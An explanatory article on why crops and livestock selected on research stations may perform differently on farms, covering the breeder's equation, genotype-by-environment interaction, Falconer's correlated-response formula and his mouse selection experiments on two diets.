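# Selection environment and target environment in plant and animal breeding

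## How breeders select, and why the trial differs from the farm

Plant and animal breeders work by repeatedly choosing parents. They measure many candidates, keep the best and multiply or mate them, so that later generations yield more grain, grow faster or resist a disease better. They take most of these measurements on research stations or in the fields and barns of breeding companies. Farmers then raise the resulting crops and animals on different land, in different weather and under different management.

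The *selection environment* is the conditions in which breeders measure and choose plants or animals, and the *target environment* is those in which farmers will grow or keep the chosen line or breed. A wheat line that outyields its rivals by a tonne per hectare in the selection environment may beat them by much less in the target environment, or lose to them. Such shortfalls arise from how genes act under different conditions and from the statistical effects of selection.

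### From crosses to a released variety

A breeder makes a new winter wheat by crossing pairs of promising parents and letting the offspring fertilise themselves for several generations, until each family becomes a *line* whose seed gives near-identical plants. *Genomic prediction for grain yield and micro-environmental sensitivity in winter wheat* describes breeding at Nordic Seed, a Danish company that starts each cycle with about 60 crosses and tests the yield of the sixth generation in small plots.

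In *Integrating genomic predictions into an applied Central European wheat breeding program*, Thomsen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the trials at the German company W. von Borries-Eckendorf. Three years before submission for registration, about 2,500 lines a year grow in one plot each at a single site. The company treats this site with fertiliser, fungicides and growth regulators, and sows established check varieties in every tenth plot for comparison. A year later about 500 lines remain, on up to four treated sites and seven untreated ones, where the crop gets no fungicide or growth regulator. In the last year about 75 lines grow on twelve treated and seven untreated sites. The best of them then go to Germany's Federal Plant Variety Office for official testing, the last step before a line becomes a variety.

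*Improving global food security through accelerated plant breeding* estimates that breeding a rice variety takes ten years or more, with about 99% of the starting material discarded along the way. Breeders tend to test lines in farmers' own fields late in the process. In the sub-Saharan African maize programme described in *More bang for your buck*, lines pass through four stages of trials before anyone tests them on farms.

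A livestock breeder has no true-breeding lines to test in many places. Each animal usually lives in one place, and the breeder judges it partly by its relatives. The chosen animals also don't go to farms themselves. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, by Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023) at the breeding company Aviagen, describes a breeding pyramid for broilers, the chickens raised for meat. At the top are the pedigree lines, where the company records more than forty measurements on each bird and makes its genetic improvement. It then multiplies and crosses the descendants over several generations, typically combining three or four lines. Getting from the pedigree birds to the birds on farms takes around four years.

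### The breeder's equation

A candidate's *genotype* is the set of gene variants it carries. Its *phenotype* is what the breeder can measure, such as the weight of grain from a plot or the weight of a lamb at four months. Soil, feed, disease and luck also affect the phenotype, so a good phenotype is imperfect evidence of a good genotype. An animal also doesn't pass its genotype to its offspring intact, because mating breaks up combinations of genes. The part of its merit that survives this is its *additive genetic value*, which is the sum of the average effects of its individual gene variants.

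*Heritability*, written h², is the share of the measured variation among candidates in a given environment that is due to inherited differences. It equals σA²/σP², where σA is the standard deviation of the additive values and σP is the standard deviation of the measured phenotypes. (Lines that breed true pass on the whole genotype, so crop breeders often use the total genetic variance as the numerator.) The same trait can have a high heritability in one place and a low one in another.

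*Selection intensity*, i, is the difference between the average of the chosen candidates and the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of the measured trait. It rises slowly as the breeder keeps a smaller fraction. Keeping the best fifth of a large population gives about 1.4, and keeping the best 3% gives about 2.3. In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, the Edinburgh geneticist Douglas Falconer (1960) kept about one mouse in four from each small litter, for an expected intensity of about 1.

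The chosen parents exceed the average by i × σP, and their offspring keep, on average, a fraction h² of that lead. The *direct response*, R, is the genetic improvement in the environment where the breeder selected, so R = h² × i × σP. Because h = σA/σP, this is the same as

R = i h σA

which is one form of the breeder's equation. Take an invented flock of lambs whose weights have a standard deviation of 5 kg and a heritability of 0.36. Then h is 0.6 and σA is 3 kg. A breeder who keeps the heaviest fifth of each sex has parents 7 kg above the average, and can expect offspring 1.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 2.5 kg heavier than the flock would otherwise have produced. The remaining 4.5 kg came from good grazing, luck and gene combinations that mating breaks up. This shrinkage happens even when the offspring live in exactly the same conditions as their parents. A fair comparison between station and farm therefore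 starts from the 2.5 kg.

### Why breeders use stations

Much of the appeal of a research station is that it raises h in that equation. Uneven soil, patchy weeds or a wet corner of the field add to σP without adding anything that a plant can pass on, so they lower h. On uniform land with even husbandry, a difference between two plots is more likely to be a difference between two lines. Replication, which means sowing the same line in several plots, also helps because the plots' errors partly cancel out. Heritability varies widely between sites. Thomsen and colleagues estimated the heritability of yield separately for each site and season, and found values from 0.19 to 0.96. For each trait, they excluded data from environments where heritability was below 0.3.

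Cost is another reason to test early lines at only a few sites. Growing all 2,500 of them at twelve sites would take 30,000 plots a year, while the data the German company supplied for all of 2019 to 2023 come from about 57,000 plots. Cheap plots also let the breeder test more candidates, which raises i. There is also little seed of a new line at first, and multiplying it takes time, so a breeder would not have enough to sow every line on every kind of farm from the start.

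### What changes on the farm

A farmer short of cash applies less fertiliser than a research station does, or none. Weeds compete with the crop, no one sprays against fungal disease, and the farmer sows only when a tractor is available or the rain comes. Livestock environments can differ in crowding, as well as in the factors that *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* (Rauw and Gomez-Raya, 2015) lists: climate, housing, social surroundings, disease pressure, and the quality and composition of feed.

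Some of the gap is deliberate, as pig breeders protect their pedigree herds from disease more strictly than ordinary farms do because an infection there would endanger the breeding stock itself. *Disentangling the dynamics of energy allocation to develop a proxy for robustness* reports that one such herd was protected in this way and that its offspring will probably live in harsher and more variable surroundings. No single farm can represent the rest, so breeders speak of the *target population of environments*, meaning all the farms and future seasons in which farmers will use a programme's products.

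The differences between station and farm would not affect the choice of a line if they reduced every line's yield equally. If each wheat line yielded exactly five tonnes per hectare less on the farm than on the station, the best line on the station would still be the best on the farm, by the same margin.

### Changes of scale and changes of rank

*Genotype-by-environment interaction* occurs whenever the differences between genotypes change in size or order from one environment to another. The invented yields below show two forms of it.

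| Case | Environment | Variety A (t/ha) | Variety B (t/ha) | A's lead (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of scale | Station | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Change of scale | Farm | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Crossover | Station | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Crossover | Farm | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Under the change of scale, both varieties keep 30% of their station yield. A is still the better choice for the farm, but its advantage shrinks from a tonne to 300 kg. In the second case the ranking changes, which makes it a *crossover interaction*, and farmers who grow A harvest half a tonne less than they would with B. Because the station yields are identical in the two cases, extra replication on the station cannot show which case applies.

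A genotype's *reaction norm* is its performance drawn as a line or curve across environments, such as a variety's yield plotted against the quality of the environment. The idea goes back to the zoologist Richard Woltereck. Rauw and Gomez-Raya recount that he found strains of water flea differed in how their head height responded to food. If the reaction norms in the crossover case are straight, they meet a third of the way from farm to station, where both varieties yield about 3.7 tonnes. Farmers who get more than that still do better with A. Whether a crossover does harm therefore depends on where real farms lie in the range of environments.

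Breeders often summarise a reaction norm by its level and its slope, and look for a high level with a flat slope. The slope alone can mislead, because in the change-of-scale case B has the flatter line but performs worse in every environment. *Genomic analysis of the slope of the reaction norm for body weight*, a study of Australian sheep, therefore suggests correcting slopes for scale when breeders use them to judge robustness.

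For the earliest of the German wheat stages, Thomsen and colleagues put the variance in yield at 18.3 for differences between lines that hold across environments, 15.2 for genotype-by-environment interaction and 21.7 for residual error (in squared quintals per hectare; a quintal is 100 kg). With those variances, if the company kept the top fifth of the lines on yield alone, the chosen lines would beat the trial average by about 10.4 quintals per hectare. Of this, 4.1 would be error, 2.9 would be a genetic advantage specific to that site and season, and 3.4 would be a genetic advantage that holds on average elsewhere. So a little over half of the genetic gain at the trial site, 3.4 out of 6.3, would carry over to other environments.

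That estimate is rough, because most lines had one plot at this stage and the interaction was estimated from the check varieties. It also covers only moves between treated sites. Thomsen and colleagues excluded yields from untreated trials because the rules of German official testing count yield without treatment as a separate trait.

Interaction variance grows relative to the variance between lines as selection proceeds. Among the last 75 lines, the variance between lines has fallen to 6.2, as expected after two rounds of selection, while the interaction variance is still 13.1. At that point, heritability from a single plot at a single site would be only about 0.24. The published heritability, which counts only differences that hold across environments, still rises from 0.33 in the first stage to 0.72 in the second and 0.82 in the third, because the company averages each line over more sites.

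### Good conditions or the conditions of use?

Long before anyone could estimate such variances, breeders disagreed about whether to select under good conditions or under those in which the breed would have to live. The Cambridge animal scientist John Hammond (1935) argued for good conditions in *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock*, on the grounds that almost every trait that matters for meat depends on environment and nutrition for its full expression.

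Hammond's argument rests on how beef animals grow. The head and legs are already large in the calf, whereas the loin, which carries the best joints, fills out late and only on ample feed. On poor pasture, animals with and without superior genes end up looking much alike, large in the head and thin in the loin, and the breeder cannot tell which to keep. As historical evidence, Hammond noted that the Aberdeen-Angus, the Shorthorn and the Hereford all came from well-fed districts, and that herds on poor range land degenerated as meat animals unless their owners kept bringing in breeding stock from richer areas. He added that Danish breeders had perfected the bacon pig by judging boars on their offspring, which were fed in a way that stimulated the desired traits.

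In terms of the breeder's equation, this claim means that good feeding raises h and σA. The claim is reasonable, and breeders can test it for any trait by estimating both quantities under both kinds of feeding. The history is weaker evidence. Rich districts may have had better markets and keener breeders as well as better grass. A herd that looks degenerate on poor range may still carry good genes, for the reason Hammond gave. The Danish pigs ate skim milk and cereals, the feed available under Danish conditions, so their success fits the opposite advice about as well. Hammond also believed that the environment could stimulate an animal to evolve new genes. Later genetic research has not supported this, but his point about telling good animals from bad does not depend on it.

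Pig breeders still have to balance conditions that allow full performance against conditions that show which animals are robust. Hammond's argument leaves open whether the genes that produce a full loin on rich feed are also the genes that matter on poor range. If they are not, a breeder can see the differences between animals clearly and still keep the wrong ones. Falconer (1952) expressed this question as a formula in *The Problem of Environment and Selection* and concluded that selecting in the target environment would usually be better unless the good conditions raised heritability a great deal.

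## Falconer's formula for selecting in one environment and farming in another

Animal breeders often improve one trait by selecting on another. A salmon breeder who wants heavier fish can breed from the longest ones, because many of the genes that make a salmon longer also make it heavier. In a worked example from *Genetic Correlation*, a University of New England lecture on animal breeding, length has a heritability of 0.16 and weight 0.09, and selecting on length increases weight 27% more than selecting on weight itself.

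In 1952 Falconer applied the same reasoning to a single trait in two places. He treated performance in the good environment and performance in the poor one as two different, genetically correlated traits. A breeder who selects on the station is therefore selecting on one trait and hoping to improve another. As with the salmon, the result depends on how closely the two traits are related genetically and how well the breeder can measure each.

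### What the genetic correlation measures

Falconer later described the genetics behind this idea in his paper on mouse growth. Some genes affect growth only on rich feed, some only on poor feed, and some on both. Selecting mice for growth on rich feed changes the frequencies of the first and third groups, but only the change in the third group affects growth on poor feed.

The *genetic correlation across environments*, r, is the correlation between the genetic values of the same candidates in the two environments. If r is 1, the candidates' genetic ranking is the same in both, while an r of 0 means that a candidate's genetic merit on the station does not predict its merit on the farm. Via and Lande (1985) explain in *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity* that r is below 1 either because different gene variants matter in the two environments or because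 the same variants have different effects in each.

If genetic values follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen candidates change order between the environments about one time in seven when r is 0.9, and about one time in four when r is 0.7. Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, examined the heights of ten inbred lines of the tobacco species *Nicotiana rustica*. Between the two most extreme growing conditions, r was 0.93 and 7 of the 45 pairs of lines changed order.

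An r of 1 still leaves room for genotype-by-environment interaction, because the differences between candidates can shrink without any change of rank. Yamada and Bell (1969), in *Selection for larval growth in Tribolium under two levels of nutrition*, note that the interaction variance for two environments equals the average of the two genetic variances minus the genetic covariance. With σAS and σAT for the standard deviations of the genetic values in the selection and target environments, that is the same as

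interaction variance = ½(σAS − σAT)² + σAS σAT (1 − r)

The first term comes from the change of scale and the second from imperfect correlation. A breeder who knows only the total can't tell how much of it could lead to choosing the wrong line, which is one reason to estimate r itself.

Burdon (1977), in *Genetic Correlation as a Concept for Studying Genotype-Environment Interaction*, gave another reason, from forestry. Forest sites are largely permanent, but tree breeders keep creating new genotypes. It would therefore be much easier to find out how well a few test sites predict the rest, and then test each new batch of trees only on those few.

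### Deriving the two responses

The breeder's equation gives the improvement from selecting in the target environment, T:

R in T = iT hT σAT

If the breeder selects in the selection environment, S, the improvement there is

R in S = iS hS σAS

To find how much of this reaches the farm, imagine a graph with each candidate's genetic value on the station along the bottom and its genetic value on the farm up the side. The geneticist Bruce Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, uses the slope of the best straight line through such a graph, which is r σAT/σAS. If the slope is 0.4, candidates with a genetic lead of 1 tonne per hectare on the station have an average genetic lead of 0.4 tonnes on the farm. Multiplying the station's response by the slope gives the *correlated response*, CR, which is the improvement in an environment other than the one where the breeder selected:

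CR in T = (r σAT/σAS) × iS hS σAS = iS hS r σAT

The same result follows from comparing accuracies. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, points out that h is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the genetic value they want to know. A farm plot therefore predicts genetic merit on the farm with accuracy hT, while a station plot predicts it with accuracy r hS, because the station plot predicts merit on the station with accuracy hS, and merit on the station has a correlation of r with merit on the farm.

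Dividing the correlated response by the direct response in T gives Falconer's ratio:

CR/R = r (iS hS)/(iT hT)

A ratio above 1 means farmers gain more from selection on the station. The genetic spread on the farm, σAT, cancels out because the goal of both programmes is to improve the same trait there.

### When the station is the better place to select

If the breeder selects equally hard in both places, the intensities cancel too, and selecting on the station gives more gain on the farm only if r exceeds hT/hS. This inequality shows how large a rise in heritability Falconer's condition requires. With r at 0.9, heritability on the station has to be at least 1.23 times that on the farm. With r at 0.7 it has to be about double, and with r at 0.5 four times as high. Because heritability can't exceed 1, there is also a level of farm heritability above which no station can do better, however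 uniform its land. At r = 0.7, that level is 0.49.

Suppose that a wheat breeder sows one plot of each line, that r is 0.7, and that the heritability of a single plot is 0.6 on the station and 0.2 on the farm. Then hS is 0.775, hT is 0.447, and CR/R is 0.7 × 0.775/0.447 = 1.21. Selecting on the station would therefore give farmers 21% more improvement than selecting on the farm.

Now let the breeder sow several plots of each line in each environment and select on the line's average. If the errors of the plots are independent, the heritability of an average over n plots is

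n h² / (1 + (n − 1) h²)

| Plots per line in each environment | Heritability of the average, station | Heritability of the average, farm | CR/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With three plots, selection on the farm is already more effective, and with ten, selection on the station gives a fifth less response. Replication helps more on the farm because the plots there have far more error. It raises hT from 0.45 to 0.85, but hS only from 0.77 to 0.97. Extra plots on the station don't change r, so the accuracy of station selection for farm merit can't rise above 0.7, while the accuracy of selection on the farm can approach 1.

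The plots have to be independent for this to work. Ten plots in one corner of a farmer's field share its soil, weeds and weather, so their average still contains much of the error that a single plot has. The two heritabilities must also refer to the plans the breeder is comparing. According to Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, plant breeders often report heritability for a line's average over a whole experiment. Comparing such a figure for the station with a single-plot figure for the farm would make the station look better than it is.

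Animal breeders can judge a ram by the average performance of his offspring, since they can't replicate him across plots as plant breeders do with a variety. Walsh gives the accuracy of this *progeny test* with n offspring as the square root of n/(n + a), where a = (4 − h²)/h². With the heritabilities above, eight offspring on farms would be about as accurate a guide to a ram's merit there as his own performance on the station. However, waiting for the offspring lengthens each round of selection.

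Lower costs or quicker results can make the station the better place to select. The same number of plots usually costs different amounts on the station and on farms, and if the station can test more lines for the same money, the breeder can keep a smaller fraction of them. If the breeder in the ten-plot example could keep the best 3% of lines on the station but only the best 20% on farms, the ratio would rise from 0.80 to about 1.3. When one scheme is quicker, breeders also divide each response by the number of years it takes. Falconer's conclusion about heritability therefore applies to programmes of similar selection intensity and length.

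*Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat* compared 50 wheat genotypes under optimal and reduced fertiliser and calculated CR/R for 24 traits. For one trait the ratio was 1.18, which favours selecting under optimal fertiliser over selecting directly under reduced fertiliser, mainly because heritability was much lower under the reduced treatment. The ratio was close to 1 for several other traits, including grain protein and nitrogen use efficiency, and direct selection was better for the rest. The 1.18 is a little too high because it relies on an estimated r of 1.05, and a true correlation cannot exceed 1. With r set to 1, the ratio is 1.12.

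### Carry-over

The *carry-over* is the fraction of the improvement made in the selection environment that appears in the target environment:

CR in T / R in S = r σAT/σAS

Carry-over, the slope from the derivation above, is easy to confuse with CR/R. Carry-over compares results on the farm with results at the station after one programme of selection, whereas CR/R compares the farm results of two programmes.

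Suppose that genetic values in the wheat example have a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes per hectare on the station and 0.3 on the farm, and that the breeder keeps the best fifth of the lines, judged on one plot each. Yield improves by 1.4 × 0.775 × 0.6 = 0.65 tonnes per hectare on the station and by 1.4 × 0.775 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.23 on the farm, so the carry-over is 0.35, or about a third of the improvement on the station. Selecting on the farm would have improved farm yield by less, 1.4 × 0.447 × 0.3 = 0.19 tonnes per hectare.

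The carry-over doesn't depend on intensity or heritability, so with ten plots per line it stays at 0.35, while CR/R falls from 1.21 to 0.80. A low carry-over therefore doesn't prove that the breeder selected in the wrong place. In the change-of-scale example from the previous section, the carry-over is 0.3 and r is 1, so the station is the better place to select whenever its heritability is higher. Carry-over can also exceed 1 if the genetic differences between candidates are larger on the farm than on the station.

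When the genetic spread is the same in both environments, the carry-over equals r. In the German wheat trials, dividing the variance between lines by the sum of that variance and the interaction variance gives a correlation of about 0.55 between two treated sites, so a little over half of the genetic gain carried over.

### What it means to underperform

People who complain that an improved variety underperforms on farms may mean that it does worse than expected from its trial, worse than a variety selected on farms would have done, or worse than the unselected stock. A variety can fall short by one of these standards but not the others.

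In the single-plot wheat example, lines selected on the station beat the trial average by 1.08 tonnes per hectare in their station plots, but beat the unselected population by only 0.23 tonnes on the farm. This is still slightly more than the 0.19 tonnes gained by selecting on the farm. With ten plots in each environment, farm selection does better, with a gain on the farm of 0.36 tonnes compared with 0.28 for station selection.

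Selection itself leaves the descendants worse than unselected stock on average only if r is negative, because every other quantity in CR = iS hS r σAT is positive. A weak positive correlation only reduces the benefit towards zero. A selected population can still decline for reasons outside the formula, such as inbreeding. The argument also applies only to traits where more is always better, such as yield. Via and Lande studied traits whose best value is intermediate and can differ between environments. For these traits, even a very high positive correlation can make a population temporarily less fit in one environment while it adapts to the other.

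Much of the gap between a line's lead in trials and its lead on farms is *regression to the mean*, as in the lamb example, and would appear even if the line were grown again on the station. If a line yields 1.0 tonne per hectare above the station average and heritability there is 0.5, its expected genetic advantage on the station is 0.5 tonnes. If r is 0.6 and the genetic spread on the farm is 0.8 of that on the station, the carry-over is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the expected advantage on the farm is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24 tonnes.

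The chosen lines have therefore lost 0.76 tonnes of their original lead, 0.50 through regression to the mean and 0.26 through the change of environment. Someone who compared only the trial and farm results would attribute the whole loss to the farm environment. To separate the two losses, a breeder has to retest the chosen lines in fresh plots on the station. The retest takes place in another season, so a small part of the apparent regression to the mean may be a response to different weather.

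These figures are averages over many such lines, and a single line can do much better or worse. If the genetic standard deviation is 0.5 tonnes on the station and 0.4 on the farm, about a quarter of lines with that trial lead would be genetically below the population average on the farm. A farmer who picked one of them could be worse off than with unselected stock, even though r is positive and selection helped on average.

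### How breeders estimate r

Because each animal grows up in only one environment, livestock breeders estimate r from relatives. They use bulls that have daughters in both environments. If the bulls whose daughters do well on the station are also the ones whose daughters do well on farms, r is high. Half-sisters share a quarter of the additive genetic variance, so their covariance is a quarter of the genetic covariance when they are in different environments, and a quarter of σAS² or σAT² when they are in the same one. The quarters cancel when the breeder divides the covariance between environments by the square root of the product of the two covariances within environments, and the result is r.

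A crop breeder can sow the same line in both environments and correlate the two sets of yields. Errors weaken that correlation, so the breeder has to correct for them:

r = (correlation between measured yields) / (hS hT)

The correction assumes that the errors in the two trials are unrelated, as *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* states in its work on intermediate wheatgrass. The correction can be large. With single-plot heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a true r of 0.7, the measured yields would correlate at only 0.24. Most of the disagreement between the trials would come from noisy plots, but a breeder who saw only the uncorrected figure might give up on the station.

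For finished lines, the formula uses the total genetic correlation instead of the additive one, and heritability uses total genetic variance instead of additive variance. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* calculates CR/R this way, with equal selection intensities. *Retrospective Quantitative Genetic Analysis and Genomic Prediction of Global Wheat Yields* uses heritabilities based only on additive variance, so the two studies' ratios are not exactly comparable.

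Estimates of r are seldom precise. Walsh warns that they typically need extremely large experiments, and Lynch and Walsh (1998), in *Genetic Correlations*, say they need substantially larger samples than the analysis of a single trait. This is partly because the correction for error divides by a small number, which magnifies the uncertainty. With 100 lines in the example above, the measured correlation of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.09. Dividing by hS hT = 0.35 gives r = 0.70 ± 0.27, even if the breeder knows both heritabilities exactly. Ten plots per line in each environment would cut the standard error of r to about 0.08.

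Published estimates have similar problems. *Effects of Genotype by Environment Interaction on Genetic Gain*, a study of red tilapia in ponds and cages, reported r as 0.90 ± 0.10 for harvest weight, 0.63 ± 0.41 for length and 0.70 ± 0.61 for survival. The survival estimate is compatible with both a perfect correlation between ponds and cages and a negative one, under which selecting for survival in ponds would reduce it in cages. Yamada and Bell estimated r for larval weight in flour beetles on good and poor food as 0.82 ± 0.04 and 0.78 ± 0.04 in two replicates. An earlier study of the same stock had found 0.60 ± 0.21, and they attributed the differences to the methods of estimation.

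A standard error can mislead by leaving out some sources of error. The wheat fertiliser study, for example, published a standard error of 0.002 for an impossible r of 1.05. Such uncertainty about r makes it hard to apply a fixed threshold, such as the New England lecture's rule that interaction has little practical importance unless r is below 0.8. In the single-plot wheat example, selecting at the station is better if r is above 0.58, but the estimate of 0.70 ± 0.27 is too imprecise to show whether it is.

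### How far ahead the formula can predict

The formula covers one selection environment and one target environment, but real farms differ from one another. Yamada and Bell credit the geneticist Alan Robertson with showing that the approach extends, at least in theory, to many environments. A breeder can also treat the average of many farms as a single target, but this hides the differences between them.

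The formula also applies to the first few generations of selection from one starting population. Selection changes the quantities in it by making some gene variants more common and, more quickly, by reducing genetic variance, as Walsh describes. The best candidates, which the breeder keeps, resemble one another more than the population did, so the genetic variance among their offspring falls. If heritability starts at 0.5 and the breeder keeps the best fifth, heritability drops to about 0.45 after one round. Most of this reduction happens in the first few generations.

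The correlation can change as well. Selection alters the frequencies of the shared genes and of those that matter in only one environment, which changes how much of the remaining variation each group causes. Falconer suspected that the effects of one group depend on which variants of the others are present, which would make the change in the correlation even harder to predict. Comparing two programmes over a long time is also difficult because the formula uses a single set of heritabilities and a single r. After several generations, a line selected on the station and a line selected on the farm are different populations, each with its own values. Falconer's mouse lines followed the formula reasonably well at first but later departed from it.

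The farm environment can also change while the breeder is selecting. If the feed improves, the r from the start of the programme applies to the old farm conditions.

### Selecting for the average of two environments

A breeder may want good performance in both environments rather than in one. James derived the expected improvement in 1961. Falconer's 1990 paper gives an equivalent and simpler form of the result, in which the change in the average of the two environments is the average of the direct response in one and the correlated response in the other:

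Selecting in S: ½(R in S + CR in T) = ½ iS hS (σAS + r σAT)

Selecting in T: ½(R in T + CR in S) = ½ iT hT (σAT + r σAS)

If the genetic spread is the same in both environments, the terms in brackets are equal, and the better place to select is the one with the larger i × h, for any r above −1. In Falconer's original problem, by contrast, a low r is a strong reason not to select at the station.

Judging selection by the average yield of two environments favours the environment with the larger genetic differences. In the wheat example with ten plots per line, selecting on the station raises the average of station and farm yields by 0.55 tonnes per hectare, and selecting on the farm raises it by 0.43. But selecting on the farm raises farm yields more, by 0.36 tonnes per hectare compared with 0.28. The average favours the station because genetic differences are twice as large there and the average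 gives station and farm yields equal weight. It is therefore the wrong goal for a breeder whose varieties will be grown on farms.

A breeder who wants good average performance across two environments can measure candidates in both and select on the average. Yamada and Bell worked out when this should beat selecting in one environment. With equal variances in the two environments it always should, although the advantage disappears as r approaches 1. With unequal variances it can do worse, because a plain average gives a noisy environment as much weight as a reliable one.

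Falconer had suggested, from his results with mice, that breeders should select upwards in the worse environment to raise average performance and downwards in the better environment to lower it. In 1990 he showed that the theory does not support this. The two expressions above have the same size for selection in either direction, so if selecting upwards changes the average more in the worse environment, selecting downwards does too.

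## Selection experiments on mice and other organisms

That suggestion came from two experiments on mice that Falconer ran in Edinburgh. In the first, published in 1952, he and M. Latyszewski selected mice for high weight at six weeks. One line could eat as much as it wanted. The other got about three-quarters of that amount, which the experimenters weighed out each day for mice in single cages. At the end they reared some mice of each line on the other ration. The line selected on full feeding showed no improvement on short rations, but the line selected on short rations had also improved on full feeding.

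This result was surprising because the formula predicts partial carry-over in both directions when r is between 0 and 1. The experiment also had several defects, and Falconer decided to repeat it on a larger scale.

### Thirteen generations on two diets

In the second experiment, Falconer replaced the weighed rations with a pellet that was half ground oat husk, which mice can't digest. He selected mice on their growth between three and six weeks of age. They could eat as much of the pellet as they liked, but over those three weeks they grew about 20% less than on normal pellets.

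He formed four lines from one stock of mixed origin. On each diet he selected one line for more growth and one for less. Each line had twelve pairs of parents per generation. He standardised each litter to eight young at birth, as nearly as he could, and kept one male and one female from it. Choosing within litters slows inbreeding and reduces the advantage a mouse gets from having a good mother.

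The first litter of each pair grew up on the line's own diet and supplied the next parents. Falconer reared the second litter on the other diet, so he could measure both the direct and the correlated response in every generation. He continued for thirteen generations. To save space he kept no unselected lines, which he conceded was perhaps wrong. He measured unselected mice only once, at generation 7.

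Falconer (1977), in *Nutritional influences on the outcome of selection*, summarised the results for the two lines selected for more growth. The line selected on the full diet improved by about 40% on that diet, from about 13 g of growth to about 18 g, but on the poor diet it grew no better than at the start. The line selected on the poor diet improved by about 30% on that diet, from about 11 g to about 14 g, and on the full diet it grew as well as the line selected there.

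No single value of r can produce both results. If r were near zero, there should have been little carry-over in either direction, and if it were high, the line selected on the full diet should also have clearly improved on the poor diet. Selection for less growth reversed the pattern. Both small lines became much smaller on the poor diet, but only the line selected on the full diet became much smaller on the full diet.

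The feed caused part of the full-diet line's failure. Falconer used a single batch of husk pellets for the first ten generations, and by generation 7 unselected mice were growing 10% less on it than at the start. A line that grew as well on the pellets as it had at the start had therefore improved a little. On the poor diet, the full-diet line was 0.64 g ahead of the unselected mice of generation 7. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two selected lines, because both ate the same pellets. On those pellets, the poor-diet line was 2.4 g ahead of the full-diet line.

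### Recovering r from the responses

Falconer could have tested the formula by estimating r and the heritabilities before he began, but that would have taken another large experiment. He worked backwards instead. Rearranging the formula gives r from the two responses:

r = (CR/R) × (iT hT)/(iS hS)

Selecting for growth on the full diet and selecting for growth on the poor diet each give an estimate, and the two estimates should agree if the theory is right.

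Take upward selection, with the full diet as T and the poor diet as S. By generation 7 the full-diet line was 2.26 g ahead of the unselected mice on the full diet, and the poor-diet line was 1.55 g ahead. The selection intensities were 0.83 on the full diet and 0.69 on the poor one. The *realised heritabilities*, meaning the total response divided by the total lead of the chosen parents, were 0.26 and 0.31. So

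r = (1.55/2.26) × (0.83 × √0.26)/(0.69 × √0.31) = 0.76

Falconer printed 0.75, and the difference is due to rounding. Upward selection judged on the poor diet gave 0.19, and the two downward comparisons gave 0.66 and 0.57. He thought three of the four estimates agreed reasonably well. The 0.19 is low because the full-diet line had improved so little when fed the poor diet. All four estimates depend on the same few unselected mice, and an error in their growth figures would make the responses look too large in one direction and too small in the other.

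To avoid this problem, he also measured the difference between the lines selected upward and downward on each diet, which does not require unselected mice.

| Generations | r, judged on the full diet | r, judged on the poor diet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 4 to 13 | 1.25 | −0.02 |
| 0 to 13 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

The theory fitted the results very well for four generations but then failed, and one of the estimated correlations is outside the possible range of −1 to 1. Most of the discrepancy was in the lines selected on the full diet. When Falconer reared these lines on the poor diet, the large and small lines diverged by 0.98 g per generation up to generation 4 and then stopped diverging. On the full diet, they continued to diverge by 0.53 g per generation. The lines selected on the poor diet showed no such halt, and when reared on the full diet they diverged by about half a gram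 per generation throughout.

Falconer thought that selection had changed the heritabilities and the correlation, but he couldn't say how. The realised heritability of growth on the full diet fell from about 70% in the first few generations of upward selection to about 12% afterwards, while under downward selection it rose from about 20% to about 45%.

### How the mice fed

After selection ended, Falconer housed some males of generation 14 singly and weighed the food they ate and the food they scattered on the cage floor. On the full diet, the two large lines gained about the same weight, 20.1 g for the full-diet line and 19.0 g for the poor-diet line. On the poor diet, the full-diet line ate 67 g and gained 1.7 g, while the poor-diet line ate 110 g and gained 11.1 g.

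The full-diet line wasted 65% of the food it took from the basket, and the poor-diet line wasted 46%. Half of each pellet was husk, so the poor-diet line may have thrown away little else, while the full-diet line must have thrown away edible food as well. Falconer suggested that the poor-diet line had become better at picking out the edible part, and that this saved it time and effort.

The test used only five mice from each line on the full diet and four on the poor diet. Several mice died in the first week, which Falconer attributed to single housing, and in one of the small lines no mouse finished the test on the poor diet. The 1.7 g gain is far below the roughly 11 g that mice of the full-diet line gained on the same feed when housed five to a cage. The test therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the lines, though the difference in wastage fits what happened during selection.

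A difference in fatness is better supported because it appeared in both Edinburgh experiments. When mice from the second experiment were reared on the full diet to twelve weeks, abdominal fat was about 1.5% of body weight in the line selected on the poor diet and 2.0% in the line selected on the full diet. Mice from the poor-diet line were also heavier. Falconer thought that if the mice were models of farm animals, the line selected under bad conditions was the better product even on good feed.

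### Bad conditions or bad luck?

In 1960 he concluded that, because any breed meets a range of conditions, breeders should select under the worst conditions it will have to face. He admitted that he had only one line for each combination of diet and direction, but two experiments on upward selection had now given the same result.

By 1977 Falconer had changed his mind and thought the most likely cause of the asymmetry was *random genetic drift*. When only 24 parents produce the next generation, some gene variants become more or less common by chance, regardless of their effect on growth. Other people's experiments on mice, rats and pigs had not shown the asymmetry, or had shown it much less strongly. If it had arisen by chance in his particular lines, the advice to select in the worst environment lost its main support.

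Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, measured how much the results of selection vary by chance. He divided one stock into six replicates and selected each in the same way for weight at six weeks, with eight pairs of parents per line. The realised heritability ranged from 25% to 46% for upward selection and from 16% to 50% for downward selection, so an experiment with only one of these replicates could have led to quite different conclusions about the stock.

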